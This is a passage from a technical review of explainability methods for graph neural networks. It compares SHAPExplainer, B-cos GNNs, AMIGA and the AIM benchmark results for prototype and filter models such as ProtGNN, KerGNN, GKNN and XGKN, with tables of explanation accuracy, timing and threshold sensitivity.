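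This rule avoids crediting matches that didn't enter the calculation, but it also gives no credit to close runners-up. Suppose the two best similarities are 4.0 and 3.9, compared with a baseline of zero. Without the best match, the maximum would still be 3.9. Shapley values for the maximum itself would credit the two matches with 2.05 and 1.95. Lundberg and Lee describe a fast way to calculate such values, but SHAPExplainer assigns all the credit to the best match.

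As Zhang and colleagues describe, the basic version of ProtGNN compares the whole graph's vector with each prototype, so it has no node scores either. SHAPExplainer therefore also samples a subgraph for each prototype and gives that prototype's full credit to every node in the subgraph. A credit of 0.9 for a five-node subgraph adds 4.5 to the sum of the node scores, so the sum no longer equals the prediction. A node's importance also depends on how many of the sampled subgraphs include it.

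### Accuracy and running time

Proszewska and Siddharth compared SHAPExplainer with three general explainers. GNNExplainer searches for a soft mask that keeps the edges most informative about the prediction. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients as the input changes from blank to its real values. Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values for parts of the input by adding those parts in random orders.

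| Model | Explainer | IoU, BA-2motifs | Seconds | IoU, MUTAG | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | GNNExplainer | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| | Shapley value sampling | 0.32 | 3.60 | 0.65 | 1.76 |
| | SHAPExplainer | 0.33 | 47.44 | 0.64 | 21.56 |
| GKNN | Shapley value sampling | 0.20 | 23.26 | 0.54 | 8.15 |
| | SHAPExplainer | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
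| KerGNN | GNNExplainer | 0.26 | 2.32 | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| | Shapley value sampling | 0.32 | 26.13 | 0.75 | 9.84 |
| | SHAPExplainer | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| XGKN | GNNExplainer | 0.16 | 6.55 | 0.77 | 6.44 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 1.59 | 0.70 | 1.53 |
| | Shapley value sampling | 0.11 | 71.87 | 0.73 | 38.61 |
| | SHAPExplainer | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

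SHAPExplainer improved accuracy most for GKNN and for XGKN on BA-2motifs. GKNN had the fewest alternatives because it is not differentiable, which rules out GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients. For KerGNN on BA-2motifs, SHAPExplainer was no more accurate than Integrated Gradients, but it took 0.06 seconds instead of 0.59. General explainers are slow on filter models because they alter the input graph many times, and the model must extract all the neighbourhoods again after each change. SHAPExplainer avoids this by reusing the responses from the original prediction.

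For ProtGNN, SHAPExplainer took 47 seconds on BA-2motifs because of the subgraph sampling. On that dataset, it was clearly more accurate than GNNExplainer but hardly more accurate than Integrated Gradients or Shapley value sampling. Proszewska and Siddharth therefore used Shapley value sampling for ProtGNN in the rest of their evaluation. On MUTAG, GNNExplainer, which does not use the prototypes, matched the correct explanation better than SHAPExplainer did.

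That doesn't mean GNNExplainer described ProtGNN's reasoning better, because a model may not rely on the known answer, as *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* also warns. The scores on BA-2motifs are also low in absolute terms. An IoU of 0.33 on a five-node shape is equivalent to marking five nodes and getting two or three right.

### Is the explanation still built in?

The filters, their responses and the total of those responses are built in because GKNN uses them to make predictions. The Shapley credits are post-hoc, because GKNN never computes them when it classifies a graph. Proszewska and Siddharth themselves list SHAPExplainer among the post-hoc explainers in their experiments.

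SHAPExplainer is still closer to the model than PGExplainer, because it trains no extra network and estimates only the last part of the calculation. How much it has to estimate depends on the step after the totals. If that step is linear, as in the earlier example, SHAP is unnecessary, and each response can be multiplied by its filter's weight. Node A would contribute 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and B and C would contribute 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.1 each. Adding these contributions and subtracting the constant 0.3 gives the exact score of 0.7 without any comparison graphs. This shortcut doesn't work with an MLP, because a filter's effect can depend on the other filters.

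The filters therefore seem best described as an intrinsic explanation of the model, and the highlighted nodes as a post-hoc explanation of the prediction, based on those filters. Even when the filters are interpretable, the explanation of a single molecule can still depend on the choice of baseline, division rule and threshold.

### B-cos GNNs

A network can also have a design that splits each prediction among the nodes without a separate procedure. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, do this by replacing the MLPs in GIN with B-cos transforms, which came from image classifiers. For an input vector *x* and a learned weight vector *w* of length 1, the output is

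$$f(x)=\|x\|\,|\cos(x,w)|^{B}\,\mathrm{sgn}(\cos(x,w))$$

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *B* sets how strongly the transform penalises poor alignment, and Groß and colleagues mostly used *B* = 2.

Suppose an atom has the vector (3, 0) and its only neighbour has (0, 4). Their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5. If *w* is (1, 0), the cosine between *w* and the sum is 0.6, and the output is 5 × 0.6² = 1.8. An ordinary linear layer would give 3. The output is also the dot product of the sum and the adjusted weights 0.6 × *w* = (0.6, 0), so the atom contributes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and its neighbour contributes nothing.

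This rewriting works for every B-cos layer and still holds when the network sums over neighbours and nodes. For each input graph, the whole network therefore reduces to one table of weights, and one forward and one backward pass give the exact contribution of every node feature. Ordinary ReLU networks allow a similar rewriting, but Groß and colleagues argue that it is less informative because nothing in a ReLU network pushes the weights to align with the inputs that matter.

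A feature with the value 0 always contributes 0, so dark regions in MNIST-75sp's digit images would contribute nothing. Groß and colleagues therefore gave each node both its brightness and one minus its brightness as features.

They compared the model with GSAT, and with GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients applied to an ordinary GIN. They built the Di-Halo-Benzene dataset from real molecular scaffolds, attaching a benzene ring with two halogen atoms to each one. The label depends on which halogen is used and where the two atoms sit on the ring. For each graph, they took as many top-ranked nodes as the correct explanation contains. This needs no threshold, but it uses the size of the correct explanation.

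| Explainer | IoU, BA-2motifs | IoU, Di-Halo-Benzene | IoU, MNIST-75sp | Milliseconds per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 291–327 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 61–78 |
| GSAT | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.4–0.7 |
| B-cos GIN | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.6–1.2 |

The B-cos model found the correct nodes most reliably on all three datasets and was far faster than the post-hoc explainers. The comparison may be unfair to GSAT, because Groß and colleagues could not reproduce all of its published accuracy and trained it with a prior of 0.7, whereas Miao and colleagues used 0.5 on BA-2motifs. The results also can't be compared with those for SHAPExplainer. GNNExplainer on a GIN scored 0.57 on BA-2motifs in these experiments but 0.25 in those by Proszewska and Siddharth, and the two groups used different node features, dataset versions and cutoffs.

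The B-cos model performed worse than GIN and GSAT on real molecules. On NCI1, its F1 score was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for GIN and 0.78 for GSAT. On a dataset of compounds tested against HIV, it was 0.73, compared with 0.79 for GIN and 0.75 for GSAT. On MNIST-75sp, the B-cos model's accuracy was 93%, compared with 90% for GIN. Raising *B* from 2 to 3 improved the explanations on the artificial data but slightly reduced performance on the real molecules. The method also requires sums instead of averages or attention, and it assigns no contributions to edges.

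Groß and colleagues tested only whether the explanations match known answers, and consider them faithful by construction because the contributions add up exactly to the prediction. But contributions can add up exactly without reflecting everything the prediction depends on. In the two-atom example, the neighbour gets a contribution of zero even though it lowers the output by 1.2. Deleting it changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3.

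### Exact scores in the wrong place

Graph neural additive networks (GNANs) show another limit of exact sums. They compute a contribution from each node's features and spread it over the graph, with weights that depend on distance. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, give the example of two neighbouring nodes, one with a feature contribution of 1 and the other with 0. If the weight is 1 for a node itself and 0.5 for its neighbour, the two nodes' importance scores are 1 and 0.5. These add up to the model's total of 1.5, but a third of that total is credited to a node whose own features contributed nothing, much as the carbon in nitromethane received a quarter of the credit.

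AMIGA, the model proposed by Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, assigns each contribution to a single node. Before training, it collects small subgraphs that are unusually common in the training data. A node's contribution then depends on its features, on how many of these subgraphs it belongs to, and on a term that combines the two. The node contributions and a constant add up to the prediction, and the subgraphs can be drawn, so AMIGA doesn't need a SHAP step. On two artificial datasets, its explanations reached AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00. AMIGA did better than GNAN on eight of ten prediction benchmarks, but ordinary GNNs did better than AMIGA on most of the real ones. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues caution that the contributions describe the model's calculation and don't predict the effect of deleting a subgraph.

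## One experiment that compares the three designs

Most results so far come from experiments on one design at a time, and these experiments use different data splits, node features and measures. Proszewska and Siddharth ran the same tests on GAT, ProtGNN, KerGNN and GKNN using six datasets, with an ordinary GIN for comparison. They call their set of measures AIM, for accuracy, instance-level explanations and model-level explanations. Of the 19 earlier evaluations they list, only five compared explanations across models, and none checked whether a model's learned graphs affect its explanations of individual predictions.

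### The ten measures

| Measure | What it compares or counts |
|---|---|
| A1, accuracy of highlighted nodes | overlap (IoU) between the explanation and the correct one |
| A2, accuracy of learned graphs | edits needed to turn the closest filter or prototype into each correct shape |
| I1, sufficiency | how often a randomly thinned graph that contains the explanation keeps its class |
| I2, necessity | how often a randomly thinned graph without the explanation changes class |
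| I3, robustness to node changes | overlap between explanations before and after other nodes' features change |
| I4, robustness to edge changes | overlap between explanations before and after other edges change |
| I5, consistency | overlap between explanations from separate runs |
| M1, correctness for nodes | overlap between explanations before and after the filters' node features change |
| M2, correctness for edges | overlap between explanations before and after the filters' edges change |
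| M3, redundancy | how closely the filters' scores rise and fall together across the dataset |

All ten run from 0 to 1. Lower values are better for A2 and M1 to M3, so Proszewska and Siddharth subtract those from 1. Sufficiency and necessity use predicted classes instead of probabilities, because a 0.2 drop in probability may not mean the same thing for different models.

The robustness tests make small changes to the part of the graph outside the explanation. Either each node there has a 10% chance of getting a random feature from the dataset, or each edge has a 10% chance of being removed while a few new edges are added. The tests count only changes that leave the predicted class the same. If the model still predicts "mutagen" for the same reason, it should highlight the same atoms.

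AIM leaves out sparsity, a common measure of how small an explanation is, because sparsity can reward explanations that omit something important. Without it, little in AIM discourages explanations that are too large. A model that marked every node would have perfect sufficiency, robustness and consistency, and its necessity would depend only on how it classified an empty graph. A1 would reveal the problem on datasets with known correct explanations. M1 and M2 would also reveal it, because they would be zero, but they don't apply to GIN and GAT, which have no filters or prototypes. For those two models, nothing would reliably reveal the problem on datasets without known correct explanations. The thresholds always drop at least a tenth of the total importance, which prevents a model from marking every node but still allows explanations that are too large.

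A2 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose a model's only filter is a chain of six nodes. Turning it into a house takes four edits (deleting an end node and its edge, then adding two edges), and turning it into a ring of five nodes takes three. If we divide each count by the edits needed to delete one graph and build the other from nothing, then subtract the result from 1, the chain scores 0.82 for the house and 0.86 for the ring, although it contains no cycle. Other ways of normalising would give lower scores. Proszewska and Siddharth don't report what a random filter would score.

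M3 uses rank correlation. If one filter's totals for three graphs are 2, 5 and 9, and another's are 10, 30 and 31, the correlation is 1 because both filters rank the graphs in the same order. The published formula divides the sum of these correlations by twice the number of filter pairs, so as written, even identical filters would score 0.5. Graph size alone can also make filters correlate. KerGNN and GKNN can add up responses over all nodes, so a larger graph tends to get a higher total from every filter.

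### Altering the filters and prototypes

M1 and M2 test whether the learned graphs that the user sees affect which nodes are highlighted. Proszewska and Siddharth compute an explanation for every graph in the dataset, alter the filters or projected prototypes while leaving the rest of the trained model unchanged, and then recompute the explanations.

For M1, each node of each filter has a 50% chance of getting a random feature from the dataset. For M2, each pair of nodes has a 50% chance of losing its edge, or of gaining one if it had none. Suppose a molecule's explanation consisted of atoms 1 to 5 before the change and atoms 2 to 6 after it. The two explanations share four atoms and cover six in total, so the overlap is 0.67 and the score is 0.33.

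M2 is a more drastic test than it sounds, because giving every possible edge an even chance of switching turns any filter into a completely random graph. A six-node filter ends up with 7.5 edges on average, whether it started as a ring or as six separate nodes. If the highlighted atoms stay the same after that, the edges in the drawing had little to do with which atoms were highlighted.

M1 is less informative on BA-2motifs and BAMultiShapes. All nodes in those datasets start with the same feature, so the test has only one feature to substitute.

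### Prediction accuracy

The table includes XGKN, the filter model that Proszewska and Siddharth designed after testing the others. IMDB-BINARY has two classes and IMDB-MULTI has three.

| Model | BA-2motifs | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG | PROTEINS | IMDB-BINARY | IMDB-MULTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 99.6% | 94.5% | 81.5% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 45.0% |
| GAT | 92.4% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 73.7% | 69.8% | 45.1% |
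| ProtGNN | 100.0% | 85.0% | 89.4% | 66.1% | 78.3% | 45.2% |
| GKNN | 99.2% | 90.7% | 75.7% | 68.5% | 61.1% | 44.1% |
| KerGNN | 99.4% | 90.4% | 81.9% | 70.7% | 71.1% | 43.7% |
| XGKN | 100.0% | 92.8% | 84.2% | 74.5% | 71.3% | 45.6% |

No design was consistently the most accurate. ProtGNN had the best result on MUTAG and the worst on PROTEINS. Proszewska and Siddharth describe the first five models as comparable in accuracy, which holds for IMDB-MULTI but not for IMDB-BINARY. There, ProtGNN was 17 points ahead of GKNN, far more than the variation between splits would explain. GKNN was at a disadvantage on that dataset because it couldn't use each node's number of neighbours, which the other models received as a feature.

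### Overlap with the correct explanation

Each model needed an explainer to highlight nodes. Proszewska and Siddharth chose each explainer mainly by how much its output overlapped with the correct explanations on BA-2motifs and MUTAG, and secondarily by speed. They used Integrated Gradients for GIN and GAT, Shapley value sampling for ProtGNN, and SHAPExplainer, which traces a prediction back through the filters' scores, for the filter models.

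Because of this choice, only the filter models' explanations come from the component that is supposed to make the model interpretable. GAT's result doesn't come from its attention weights, and ProtGNN's highlighted nodes don't come from its prototypes.

| Model | A1, BA-2motifs | A1, BAMultiShapes | A1, MUTAG | A2, BA-2motifs | A2, BAMultiShapes | A2, MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.78 | – | – | – |
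| GAT | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| ProtGNN | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| GKNN | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| KerGNN | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| XGKN | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Even the best score on BA-2motifs is modest, equivalent to marking five nodes and getting three or four right. BAMultiShapes was much harder for every model. Part of the reason may be that a graph can belong to class 0 because it lacks a second shape. A model that predicts class 0 by default doesn't need to use the one shape that is present, but the correct explanation still includes that shape.

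Among the older filter models, GKNN's learned graphs were closer to the planted shapes than KerGNN's on both artificial datasets, and KerGNN's were slightly closer on MUTAG. These differences are small compared with what a plain chain of nodes might score.

### Why an ordinary GIN did so well

None of the four older interpretable models beat GIN's overlap by more than 0.02 on any dataset, and most scored lower. Proszewska and Siddharth conclude that adding an interpretable component doesn't guarantee good explanations.

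The result depends a lot on the explainer, though. On BA-2motifs, Integrated Gradients gave GIN an overlap of 0.50, Shapley value sampling gave 0.41 and GNNExplainer gave 0.25. With GNNExplainer, GIN would have ranked last among the five models. Someone with a new dataset and no correct explanations to compare against wouldn't know which of the three to trust, so they shouldn't expect the 0.51 that GIN can reach with a well-chosen post-hoc explainer.

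A high overlap also doesn't show that the explanation describes the model. *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the patterns that determine the correct label ("decisive") from those a particular model's predictions respond to ("sensitive"). A1 measures agreement with decisive patterns, which a model may not use.

GIN's success removes one argument for the interpretable designs, that they are needed to find the right nodes. Filters and prototypes still provide a picture of what the model has learned over the whole dataset. GIN provides no such picture, so its A2 column is empty. The value of that picture depends on whether the model uses it, which M1 and M2 address.

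### The other measures

Proszewska and Siddharth give these results as charts, so the comparisons here are in words.

ProtGNN scored better than the two filter models on sufficiency and necessity, which suggests that its highlighted nodes included more of the information its predictions depended on. However, on datasets with no known correct explanations, each model's threshold was chosen to maximise the sum of these two measures, so those scores are best cases.

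ProtGNN was less robust than the filter models. Small changes that did not affect its prediction still changed its explanation. Proszewska and Siddharth attribute this to the way ProtGNN samples subgraphs. The explainer could also be a cause, because Shapley value sampling is itself random.

Consistency was low for ProtGNN and both filter models, especially on the real datasets. A chemist who retrained one of these models might see different atoms highlighted in the same molecule. GIN and GAT scored about the same overall on the instance-level measures, with GIN somewhat ahead, so attention brought no visible benefit.

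Filters and prototypes were also highly redundant. If a model's eight filters rank the graphs in nearly the same order, a user who studies all eight drawings learns little more than they would from one.

### When altered filters leave the explanation unchanged

Changing the filters or prototypes often had little effect on the highlighted nodes. Proszewska and Siddharth suggest that the models may not use their learned concepts as effectively as intended. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that ProtGNN's predictions hardly changed when they removed its top-ranked prototypes.

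For filter models there is another possible explanation, which follows from how the random walk kernel treats graphs without node features. Take two nodes, one whose neighbourhood is a triangle and one whose neighbourhood is a chain of three, and compare them with a filter by counting shared walks up to length 2:

| Filter | Response at the triangle | Response at the chain | Triangle's share of the credit |
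|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 189 | 105 | 64% |
| Chain of three | 105 | 61 | 63% |

Replacing a triangular filter with a chain lowers the response at each node by more than 40%, which shows that the model uses the filter. But the replacement hardly changes how credit is divided between the two nodes. The node in the denser neighbourhood gets more credit with either filter because more walks pass through it, so the filter's shape doesn't determine which node ranks higher. The highlighted nodes would change only if the new totals altered the filters' credits enough to reorder the nodes.

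Large explanations have a similar effect. If each explanation marks 20 of a graph's 25 nodes, any two share at least 15, so their overlap can't fall below 0.60 and the M2 score can't exceed 0.40.

A more direct check would be to measure how many predictions change when the filters change. If a model classified just as well with random filters, its learned filters would not explain its predictions. If its accuracy collapsed but the highlighted nodes stayed the same, the problem would be in the step from filters to nodes. M1 and M2 can't distinguish these cases, but in both, a user would be wrong to assume that a drawing of a filter accounts for the highlighted nodes in a molecule.

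### XGKN

Proszewska and Siddharth used these results to redesign KerGNN as XGKN. They chose KerGNN over GKNN because gradient descent can train all of it, which makes it easier to scale. XGKN differs from KerGNN in four ways.

**Walks from the central node.** When KerGNN compares a filter with a node's neighbourhood, it counts shared walks between any nodes in that neighbourhood. XGKN counts only those that start at the central node *v*:

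$$K(v,H)=\sum_{p=0}^{|H|}\;\sum_{u}\sum_{v',\,u'} s_{vv'}\,s_{uu'}\,(A^p)_{vu}\,(B^p)_{v'u'}$$

Here *u* is the node where the walk ends, and *v*′ and *u*′ are the start and end of the matching walk in the filter *H*. *A* and *B* record the edges of the neighbourhood and the filter, |*H*| is the number of nodes in the filter, and *s* is the similarity between two nodes' features. The aim is to make relevant and irrelevant nodes easier to tell apart.

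XGKN rescales every node's feature vector to the same length. Without rescaling, a filter with feature vectors ten times as long would respond a hundred times as strongly to every node, because the kernel multiplies two similarities. Rescaling also rules out filters like the ring of 0.71 carbon and 1.41 chlorine that imitated carbon tetrachloride.

**Entropy instead of a sum.** KerGNN can add up a filter's responses over the graph. XGKN divides all the responses by their overall size and computes

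$$z_i=\sum_v r_{vi}\ln r_{vi}, \qquad r_{vi}=\frac{R_{vi}}{\|R\|}$$

where *R* is the table of responses, with a row for each node *v* and a column for each filter *i*. Suppose ‖*R*‖ is the sum of all the responses, and one filter accounts for 60% of it. If that 60% comes from a single node, *z* is −0.31. If it comes equally from three nodes, *z* is −0.97. A plain sum would be the same in both cases, so the new formula tells the classifier how concentrated the matches are.

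In the experiments, XGKN uses a single linear layer to predict the class from the filters' values. Each filter therefore adds its value times a weight to the class score, and no hidden layer mixes the filters first.

SHAPExplainer divides a filter's credit among the nodes in proportion to their terms in the entropy sum, and *r* ln *r* is largest in size when *r* is about 0.37. A node with a share of 0.9 has a term of −0.09, while a node with a share of 0.1 has a term of −0.23, so the weaker match would get more credit. This should be rare in practice, because a 25-node graph with eight filters has 200 responses, and few of them would come near 37% of the total.

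### What the redesign improved

XGKN's explanations overlapped with the correct ones more than KerGNN's did, scoring 0.50 versus 0.33 on BA-2motifs, 0.31 versus 0.10 on BAMultiShapes and 0.80 versus 0.76 on MUTAG. Its predictions were also more accurate on all six datasets, by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Proszewska and Siddharth also report that XGKN isolated the necessary nodes better and that altering its filters changed its explanations more.

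XGKN did not do better on every measure. On the artificial datasets, GKNN's filters were closer to the planted shapes, with A2 scores of 0.80 and 0.83 against XGKN's 0.77 and 0.78. XGKN's score on BA-2motifs also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.13 compared with 0.01 for GKNN. GIN matched XGKN's overlap on BA-2motifs, and ProtGNN predicted better than XGKN on MUTAG and IMDB-BINARY.

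XGKN's filters are no easier to read than KerGNN's. Their edges are continuous, and each node has 16 learned numbers instead of a chemical element. XGKN also still counts walks, so without node features it cannot distinguish two filters with the same walk counts.

There is reason for caution about the best result, because the three general explainers, when applied to XGKN on BA-2motifs, all scored far below SHAPExplainer and lower than marking every node would. Proszewska and Siddharth see this as a sign that SHAPExplainer suits XGKN, but it could also mean that the nodes with the strongest kernel responses are not the ones whose removal or alteration changes the output most. On MUTAG, the four explainers' scores were much closer together.

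The new model combines all four changes, so the results don't show which of them helped. Proszewska and Siddharth also evaluated it with the measures that had guided its design.

### How much the thresholds matter

Proszewska and Siddharth chose the thresholds that best matched the correct explanations. Moving them by 0.1 had these effects on BAMultiShapes and MUTAG:

| Model and dataset | Threshold 0.1 lower | Chosen threshold | Threshold 0.1 higher |
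|---|---|---|---|
| KerGNN, BAMultiShapes | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| XGKN, BAMultiShapes | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| KerGNN, MUTAG | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| XGKN, MUTAG | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

XGKN's clearest lead over GIN and ProtGNN was on BAMultiShapes, where GIN scored 0.21 and ProtGNN 0.22. That lead disappears when the threshold is slightly off the best one. The other two models' scores might also fall with a different threshold, but nobody has tested that.

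### Tests of other designs

The AIM study includes no subgraph-selecting models such as GSAT, the type for which degenerate explanations are best documented. Zhu and colleagues partly fill this gap by comparing 13 explanation methods on three networks and four scientific datasets, two from particle physics and two from biochemistry. Each input was a cloud of points, which they turned into a graph by connecting nearby points. The built-in methods included VGIB and two versions of LRI, which comes from the group behind GSAT.

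Post-hoc methods were generally good at finding the patterns a model responded to but poor at finding the patterns that determined the correct label. LRI was good at finding the patterns that determined the label. Some built-in methods found both, and others found neither. Post-hoc explanations also varied greatly between models trained from different random seeds, even when all the models predicted well. Combining the explanations of several models brought them much closer to the patterns that determined the label. More accurate models tended to rely more on these patterns.

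These results look less favourable to post-hoc explainers than GIN's 0.51 does. The datasets differ, and Zhu and colleagues included no prototype or filter models, so even together the two studies can't settle the question.

Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks*, compared six ordinary networks that used GCN, GraphSAGE (another standard GNN), GAT or GIN layers. The networks classified single nodes in three citation graphs and two graphs of products bought together. Most of the explanations came from GNNExplainer. The researchers left out ProtGNN because its published code handles only whole-graph classification.

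Lukyanov and colleagues measured stability as the distance between explanations before and after adding a little noise, so lower is better. GIN was the least stable, with 0.49 on the citation graphs, compared with 0.37 for GAT and 0.30 for two-layer GCN and GraphSAGE. They suggest that GIN's vectors are sensitive to the exact structure of a neighbourhood, so removing one node can change them a lot.

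The training method affected stability more than the type of layer did. The figures above average over seven defences against adversarial attacks and one run without a defence. For two-layer networks on the citation graphs, stability was 1.50 without a defence and between 0.16 and 0.30 with one. Differences in training could therefore also explain some of the differences between designs in the AIM study.

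The studies also define consistency differently. Lukyanov and colleagues compared graded scores from repeated runs and found consistency close to 1 for every network. Proszewska and Siddharth compared the sets of nodes selected by a cutoff, where a small change in score can add or remove a node, and found low consistency for filter and prototype models.

No other published test seems to put attention, prototype and filter models through the same measures.

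### Studies with people

None of AIM's ten measures involves a human reader. A few studies have asked people to judge explanations of GNNs, mostly to evaluate a new method:

- *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) showed participants a sentence from a film review, its sentiment and several graphs with the important words shaded. They picked the graph that best explained the sentiment. This tests whether an explanation fits the sentence, and a model could have used other words.
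- *GraphXAIN* (2024) had 20 machine-learning researchers and practitioners judge six examples on qualities such as trust, satisfaction and convincingness. People in other fields might respond differently.
- In *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), the authors themselves rated explanations of ten predictions without knowing which method had produced each one.
- *GnnXemplar* (2025) asked 60 people to choose between a written explanation and a drawing of a subgraph with the same content. They preferred the text in 200 of 300 comparisons.

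The last result matters most for filters and prototypes, because both rely on drawings. The researchers deliberately chose a small, simple subgraph for one of the five questions, and participants had no significant preference on that question. A filter with six or eight nodes is closer to that subgraph than to a crowded neighbourhood, so the general preference for text may not apply to it.

None of the four studies compared the three designs. They mainly measured which explanations people liked or found convincing, but a convincing explanation doesn't necessarily help people predict the model's output for the next molecule.
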